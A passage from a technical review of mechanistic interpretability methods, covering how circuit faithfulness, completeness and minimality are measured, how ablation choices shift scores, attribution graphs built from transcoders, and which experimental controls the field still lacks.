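- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

In the earlier example of a network with two redundant components, A and B, the circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If a researcher ablates A, the circuit is empty, while the full model still works through B. The circuit with both components is complete. It is also minimal because ablating A destroys the behaviour once B is gone, even though ablating A alone changes nothing.

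GPT-2's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues ablated random subsets or whole groups of heads, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. They then searched, one component at a time, for subsets whose removal would widen the gap between the two, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

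They also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have been preferred on faithfulness alone. Ablating random subsets and whole groups showed it was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Testing a circuit for completeness resembles training a new probe after erasing a property, since both check whether the rest of the network can still do what the researcher meant to remove. Requiring a circuit to be minimal serves the same purpose as limiting a probe's size, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, just as a large enough probe can fit any labels.

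Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, adding a sentence that repeats the right name too should confuse it. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. This is the same kind of control as changing a suspected cue in a probing dataset. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

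### How the choice of ablation moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that together define an ablation. The seven earlier studies it reviews each used a different combination.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads, neurons or latents |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single connection, or a whole path from input to output |
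| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Destroy the signal on a normal prompt, or restore it on a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They kept Wang and colleagues' circuit fixed and varied the test. Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. When they also treated each token position separately, the median was well above 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This version matters because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some versions gave scores below 0%, which means the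 circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many single prompts. They advise researchers to report the worst cases too.

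A small transformer with a known algorithm shows how the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. The transformer was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights, and it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs each token's position, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the value on this connection with its value on another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the positions, and the network fails.

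An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, but the discovery methods it tested ablate using values from other inputs, so they seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the name task, replacing activations with averages over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. If zeros are used instead, the circuit also has to include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name. Amnesic probing has the same difficulty because its results depend heavily on the erasure method. A circuit's score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states all six choices and reports how much the score changes under other reasonable ones.

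### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used random sets of connections as a control, like the random directions in amnesic probing, along with two tests that compare the circuit with the full model:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often. The probability that the circuit scores higher on a random example must lie within 0.1 of one half.
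- Independence requires that, after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score has no statistical relationship to the full model's. This is close to checking that a new probe fails after erasure.
- Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a connection that plays no role. To estimate how much a useless connection matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from them. A circuit connection should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

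They applied the tests to circuits for six tasks. Two of the circuits came from Tracr, so their structure was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient (Wang and colleagues' circuit) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
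| Completing a range of years with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each example, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every example fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing any of the three tests means only that the test did not detect a violation, and passing is easier with too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

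Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for the task with years, and about a fifth in the circuit for the name task, without making either circuit less faithful. Wang and colleagues found that every component mattered, but the two findings may be compatible because the tests were different. Wang and colleagues tested heads and allowed themselves to ablate other components first, while Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from an intact circuit. A backup head could easily pass the first test and have connections that fail the second.

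The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Ablating any of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models also did more damage than ablating a random set of connections of the same size from outside that circuit.

However, the damage caused by ablating a circuit is a poor measure on its own. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered prompts, ablating the name circuit hurt performance more than ablating the entire model, but this did not happen when they replaced them with zeros.

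### Whether faithfulness selects the better circuit

Automated methods can produce many candidate circuits, and researchers often use faithfulness to choose among them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits. They ran four discovery methods up to 30 times per task and scored every circuit on faithfulness and behaviour. The faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On most tasks, the behavioural score measured how often the circuit's answers agreed with the full model's on 100 other prompts.

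They always computed the behavioural score by replacing activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, but for faithfulness they also tried averages and zeros. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better behavioural score has the lower faithfulness. The table covers four tasks on pretrained models. The numbers in parentheses are the average behavioural loss, in percentage points, from choosing the more faithful circuit in a misranked pair.

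| Discovery method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient | 15.9% (1.82) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG, which averages several gradients | 24.4% (1.10) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC, which ablates connections one by one | 20.6% (0.87) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the connections | 13.2% (1.96) | 42.9% (11.75) |

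The largest loss, 11.75 points, therefore applies only to Edge-SP circuits scored with zeros, and only to the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly. Averaged over all Edge-SP pairs, the loss is about 5 points with zeros and about 0.3 points with values from other prompts.

The behavioural score also depends on an ablation, so the column for zeros partly shows that two kinds of ablation give different results, as Miller and colleagues had found. The other column is better evidence of a problem with faithfulness itself, because both scores use the same kind of replacement. But the losses in that column are one or two answers in a hundred, and chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain some of them.

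Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the unfamiliar inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it changes. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the model's original activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some restored most of what they had ablated, so it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. The size of the change less easily explains the 60 cases in which restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

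Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently, but those scores measured different things. For circuits, researchers want both scores to identify the same thing. Geng and colleagues point out that even their behavioural score measures agreement with the model's answers, not whether the circuit is the right mechanism.

### Error bounds when there are many candidates

Searching through many circuits also creates the selection problem that arises with large dictionaries. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives error bounds that account for this. If a score lies between 0 and 1 and a researcher averages it over n randomly chosen tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

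√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For K candidate circuits, the researcher replaces δ with δ/K so that the bounds hold for all of them at once. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.030 for one circuit and 0.046 for the best of 100. The bound grows slowly with K because K appears only inside a logarithm, as the number of latents did in the estimate of the best chance match.

These bounds assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A researcher who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider bound, which is 0.070 here for a single circuit. Asiaee also describes a bound that shrinks when the scores vary little. It was about 0.005 for several circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small. Asiaee's method serves the same purpose as the multiple-testing corrections in studies of probes and latents. It also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures if they reweight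 the results.

A circuit's score can be estimated precisely even if the circuit has the wrong causal structure. In Asiaee's experiment, a circuit of three name-mover heads scored 0.964 and a 13-head circuit scored 0.972. The test runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The name movers' outputs already contain the name they copied, so restoring them can bring back the answer even though the three heads leave out how the model picked that name. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimating a score but not that of identifying the right causal structure.

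### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits instead of judging single circuits. It covers the name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For a circuit C in a network N, it measures

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The other is the area between this curve and 1, where 0 is best. It rewards circuits that behave like the model, including components that work against the right answer.

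On the second measure, where 0 is perfect, random circuits scored about 0.7 and the best methods scored below 0.1 on most tasks. The benchmark also includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection in that circuit above a false one 81% of the time. Ablating connections one at a time scored 0.02 on GPT-2's name task, but on the known circuit it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, which is worse than random ranking. The two results come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, but the results still show why it is valuable to check a method against a known answer. Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task provided the same kind of check for probing.

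A second part of the benchmark tests where a network stores the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE latents did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which nonlinear methods improved substantially on these results. Sutter and colleagues could use nonlinear maps to align algorithms even with untrained networks, so such gains need a random-network control before they count as better explanations. In the competition's circuit part, combining several methods worked well, as did dropping components with unstable effects.

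Researchers have also begun to replace the single score with a set of checks. The software released with *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports six diagnostics and matched baselines for each circuit, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

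In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in small networks, which nobody can do in a large model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

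They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 0.75. Interpretations had to be consistent from one layer to the next, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

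Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when they started from algorithms. They tested two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' variables in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each.

The problem worsened with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

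Probing had no standard control for this problem, although researchers found that several sets of directions can encode the same property. The closest practice is to fit several probes and compare what they rely on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem as one of underspecification and overdetermination.

### Which claims this defeats

The 85 circuits show how many candidates can remain when the only test is correct output. Méloux and colleagues did not require these circuits to be complete or minimal, so some may differ only by a connection that does nothing, and others may be halves of a redundant mechanism, like A and B. Requiring completeness would rule out the halves. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test, but more than one could be correct. If a network stores the same intermediate result in two places, both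 locations are correct, although Méloux and colleagues count them as conflicting explanations. Two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are a more serious conflict, and only further interventions or stricter criteria could decide between them.

Several circuits can be sufficient for a behaviour under a stated ablation, so non-uniqueness does not refute the claim that a given circuit is sufficient. It also does not refute the claim that a particular head contributes, which researchers can test by ablating that head in the full model. However, researchers who find a faithful circuit cannot conclude that it is the only one unless they have looked for rivals and excluded them. Similarly, they cannot conclude from one consistent interpretation that the network runs that algorithm unless they have excluded rival interpretations.

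Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the model. That depends on the kind of control. Deleting a circuit will not remove a behaviour if another circuit that can produce it remains, so for this use the explanation must be complete, even if no one claims it is unique.

It is still unclear how far the counts apply to language models, which have far more components but also use them for far more tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with quite different connections in Pythia shared a core that produced nearly all of the behaviour, so different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Rai and colleagues, however, found circuits that failed when the prompt template changed. A researcher can check for both possibilities by extracting a circuit several times and testing each version on the others' prompts,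 then claim only the part that keeps its function.

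## Circuits built from dictionary features

Attention heads and the connections between them are parts of the network, so researchers can disagree about what a head does but not whether it exists. A latent belongs to a second model trained to imitate the network, so a circuit made of latents can describe that second model correctly and still be wrong about the network. Researchers accept this risk because a single head often has several unrelated functions, while a latent often responds to something a person can name.

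### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Suppose they want to explain a score m, such as a model's preference for "are" over "is". They run the model on a prompt with a plural subject and on a copy with a singular one. If a latent's activation is z on the first prompt and z′ on the second, its estimated effect on the score is

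(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

The latents with the largest estimated effects become the circuit's nodes. Because SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, Marks and colleagues also include the remainder, x − x̂, as an error node. Without error nodes, low faithfulness could mean either that the researchers chose the wrong latents or that the SAE reconstructs badly. But a circuit that includes them can be faithful because much of the effect passes through the unexplained remainder, so readers need to know how much.

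Marks and colleagues also used these circuits to stop a biased classifier from using gender to distinguish professors from nurses. They found the latents that most affected the classifier's answers, read examples of each, and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. The edited classifier was much more accurate on balanced data, while ablating random latents did not help. After retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. SAEBench later automated this experiment as spurious correlation removal.

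This is a good test of the latents' labels, because the researchers chose which latents to ablate by their apparent meaning and then measured accuracy on data that would expose a mistake. Like the SAEBench version, it does not show that gender was no longer decodable or that the language model itself uses these latents.

### Transcoders and replacement models

An MLP usually sits between SAEs in two layers, and its response to one latent depends on everything else in the activation. This makes it hard to assign a fixed strength to the connection between two latents. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable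 as SAEs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents' activations there and the predicted MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

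L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here y^ℓ is the MLP's true output, wᵢ concatenates latent i's decoder vectors for all layers, and λ and c are constants. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

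A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Even so, a replacement model that gives a different answer half the time cannot be reproducing the original's computation closely on those prompts.

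### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's error back at each layer and token, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on that prompt. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly. Adding back the error would guarantee this match even for a transcoder with random directions, so the match is not evidence for the latents.

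With these quantities fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of latent s to latent t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) measures how strongly t reads what s writes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between latents, the prompt's tokens, error nodes and possible outputs.

The full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into every node to sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

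B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. In one graph about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, and a looser threshold left 236. They then combine latents with similar roles by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph has a path from "Dallas" to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". This suggests that the model finds the state as an intermediate step but also uses a shortcut.

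### How much influence comes from error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measure the role of errors with two scores. The completeness score is the share of nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The table compares a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer. The scores come from one example prompt and the path lengths from another.

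| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | One transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average number of steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

In the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the output therefore starts at error nodes, which have no explanation. Errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens, 64% of the influence on a two-step path leads back to the prompt, and 41% on a four-step path. Applying the same rule to the average path lengths gives 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder's advantage may thus come mostly from shorter paths rather than from explaining each step better.

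Open transcoders have since reached higher scores on small models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In some graphs, however, errors hide the mechanism entirely. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

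### A transcoder that takes a different route

Shorter paths are an advantage only if the network's computation is equally short. A transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly and still skip a step that the network performs.

Suppose a network receives four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. An early layer checks each pair, and a later layer combines the results. A transcoder that follows these steps needs three active latents when the answer is yes. But the inputs have only 16 possible combinations, so the transcoder could instead give each combination its own early latent, which writes both intermediate results and the final answer. If these three results are orthogonal unit vectors, a sparsity penalty based on the length of each latent's output is √3, or about 1.7, for the single latent and 3 for the three separate ones.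 The penalty therefore favours the version that skips the later step. The circuit graph would then show the inputs producing the answer directly, although in the network the answer depends on the intermediate results.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give a possible example. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain of Copenhagen latents into first-layer latents, so this interaction disappears from the graph. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

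A transcoder could compute an MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, which resembles the problem that flexible alignment maps could compute an algorithm's answer themselves. Having to match the MLP output at every layer constrains a transcoder more than matching only the final answer would, but it does not rule this out.

### Perturbing the original model

An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which Ameisen and colleagues test by changing latents in the original model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents. The Texas latents became less active, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. Replacing the Texas latents with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". RAVEL tests the same kind of specific prediction.

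Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of these changes, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the result. Their experiment with the planned rhyme "rabbit", which Peng and colleagues cite, included a control for location. The latents for possible rhymes were active at the line break before the verse. Changing the planned word there affected the end of the line, but the same change at other tokens had no effect.

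Other predictions are less exact. For 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the idea that Haiku computes the last digit in a separate pathway, but doesn't confirm exactly how that pathway works.

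For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72. They used absolute values, so the correlation does not show whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect.

Some of the agreement between predicted and measured effects is also automatic. Suppose latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention fixed, the effect of A on B follows almost directly from the weights used to draw the edge between them. Checking whether C and the word then change as predicted is informative because those changes depend on the original model's layers.

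Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which means the difference between them was about 63% as long as the change itself. Li's test of matching latents across SAEs, by comparison, allowed an error of at most 0.25. The difference grew substantially over later layers, so attribution graphs seem more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long chains.

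The case studies generally worked better than these figures suggest, but they tested coarser predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, often needed to set them to negative values, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They could run the same search on groups of unrelated latents with similar activity to show how much that choice inflates the result.

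The perturbation tests also fix attention patterns, so, like the graph, they leave out how those patterns are formed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its choice of "B" to a latent for tokens following "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on where the model attended. Draye and colleagues' library also keeps attention fixed.

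### Labels and a known mechanism

Researchers name most latents in a graph by reading the texts that activate them, so the names can be wrong in the same ways as names for SAE latents. Addition allows a precise check because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on ordinary text examples, such as mistaking a latent that activates on sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that activates on any sum ending in 5. They expect such distinctions to be much harder to make for latents about subjects like refusal.

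A label may also be broader than any single latent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A group labelled "say 'during'" can therefore consist of different latents on different prompts. Researchers can test a label by deriving it from a latent's connections before reading any examples, so that the examples can count as new evidence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* does this in its "blind case studies".

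Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested attribution graphs on a task that researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, whose replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time. Goodfire then built a graph for this prompt and measured which years the most influential latents promoted for all the other starting years.

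The graph contained latents relevant to the task, but many worked differently from the known neurons. The strongest one for the answer "18" promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, including 62 after 90. "Greater than" had seemed a good label for it because it was active before larger years in ordinary text. Another latent was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted years from about 10 to 30. A researcher who saw only the graph for 1711 could mistake either latent for a general comparison.

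In a joint report with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that another of Goodfire's latents promoted even years over odd ones, which does not help with the task. They attribute the narrow latents to the way sparse training divides up a computation, and suggest comparing graphs for many prompts. They also report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show something more like a lookup table.

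Goodfire says its result validates the method's ability to find interesting structure. The evidence supports that, but also shows that a graph can include the right part of a mechanism without capturing its general rule. Goodfire chose to discuss latents with clear or interesting interpretations, so these examples do not show how often the graph's other latents were interpretable.

### Which prompts become case studies

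Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. Readers therefore cannot infer from these cases how common a mechanism is, because prompts with readable graphs may be those on which the model uses simpler computations. The selection does not undermine a finding about a single prompt if the perturbations confirm it.

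Even within one kind of prompt, researchers may not find the same mechanism every time. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word. To estimate how often a mechanism occurs, researchers could fix a list of prompts in advance and report every graph. Ameisen and colleagues averaged scores for different transcoders over 260 randomly chosen prompts, so this approach is feasible for measurements that do not require a person to interpret each graph.

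### Latents with no measurable effect on their own

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) examined how many active latents matter on a given prompt in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. They used public cross-layer transcoders for two small models and the name task with John and Mary. They changed active latents one at a time and measured the effect on the model's output. They also ranked the latents by a gradient estimate, adjusted for interactions between them, and measured how faithful the replacement model remained when it kept only the top-ranked latents. The table counts a latent twice if it is active at two tokens.

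| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per prompt | 5,190 | 4,188 |
| Latents with a non-zero effect when changed alone | 185 | 255 |
| Faithfulness with the top 100 latents | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness with the top 800 latents | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Only 4% of Gemma's active latents and 6% of Llama's had any measurable effect on their own. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and to other latents compensating for the change. One pair in Llama fits that explanation. They define the synergy of two latents as

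synergy = M(both) − M(first alone) − M(second alone)

where M is how much of the model's performance the latents recover. For a latent active on words starting with J and one active on "Jacob", the synergy was −0.375, so their contributions overlapped.

However, redundancy may not explain most of the zeros, because compensation usually shrinks an effect without cancelling it exactly. If Chen and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on an altered prompt, as is common in such tests, every latent with the same value on both prompts would have no effect by construction, including all latents on words before the prompts first differ. Rounding could also turn very small effects into zeros. Setting latents to zero instead, or counting only those whose values differ, would show how much redundancy remains.

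A latent's activation on a prompt is poor evidence that the model needs it there. But a latent may still matter even if a single ablation has no effect. Chen and colleagues found that ranking latents by their individual effects worked about as well as other methods for the top 50, but adding more latents by that ranking hardly improved the circuit.

They also report that matching 100 chosen latents would take about 4,000 randomly chosen active ones, which is almost all of Llama's active latents. Random selection is an easy control to beat because even a set that large can miss an essential latent. Choosing the 100 most active latents is a better baseline, and it also did clearly worse than their method. But the 100 latents their method chose recover only 35 to 40% of the model's preference for the right name, so a graph of that size leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

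### Baselines for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with single-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons, ignoring neurons whose activation was below a threshold. Cross-layer transcoders scored highest on interpretability, and neurons scored much lower than both kinds of transcoder. These baselines help researchers choose a method, but neither is a null model, because both describe the same trained network.

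Researchers could build a null model by training a transcoder on a network with random weights, or by freezing a transcoder's directions at random values and training the rest. Completeness and replacement scores from these versions would show how much of a good score requires a trained network or learned directions. Perturbation results need the same comparison, since the direct effects should agree with the graph in a random network too. To test whether readers find convincing stories in any graph, researchers could mix graphs from trained and random networks and ask people to explain each one without knowing its source, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with lists of sentences.

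## Which controls are now routine and which are still missing

Training SAEs for every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use dictionaries trained by a large laboratory and compare them on a shared evaluation suite. How far they can trust a latent then depends partly on the controls in the original work or the suite. In a small sample of original work and suites, comparison with simple baselines is routine. Comparison with untrained networks or random circuits of matched size is occasional, and none of the sample shuffles labels or trains new probes after an ablation.

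### A sample of seven documents

Four of the documents introduced major sets of dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models and adds transcoders. *Qwen-Scope*, from the Qwen team, is the largest 2026 release in the sample. The other three documents are evaluation suites: SAEBench (which includes a version of RAVEL), AxBench, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB).

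The two Gemma releases serve here only as evidence of what they contain and how their makers trained them. The control ratings are based on the three suites, the training and steering sections of *Qwen-Scope*, and two later audits that cover *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one by Lin and Liu and the other by Noël (2026) in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Five documents are too few to estimate how common a control is in the field. "No example" in the table means only that the control doesn't appear in this evidence, and researchers may have run it without reporting it.

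| Control | Early use in probing research | Counterpart for features and circuits | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong simple baseline | Conneau and colleagues, 2018: averaged word vectors | Linear probes, difference-in-means, prompting, plain neurons | Routine in the suites (all three) |
| Untrained network | Conneau and colleagues, 2018 | SAE or circuit search on random weights | Occasional: SAEBench |
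| Random dictionary | None; limits on probe size come closest | SAE with a frozen random encoder or decoder | No example |
| Second distribution | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021, for BERT's neurons | New kinds of text for latents, new templates for circuits | Occasional: *Qwen-Scope*, SAEBench |
| Ablation with matched controls | Elazar and colleagues, 2020: random directions | Equally active latents, random circuits of equal size | Occasional: MIB |
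| Several seeds | No single source | Retrained SAEs, repeated circuit searches | No example |
| Random labels | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Shuffled labels when choosing or describing latents | No example |
| New probe after removal | Elazar and colleagues, 2020 | New probe after ablating latents | No example; SAEBench reuses the old probe |
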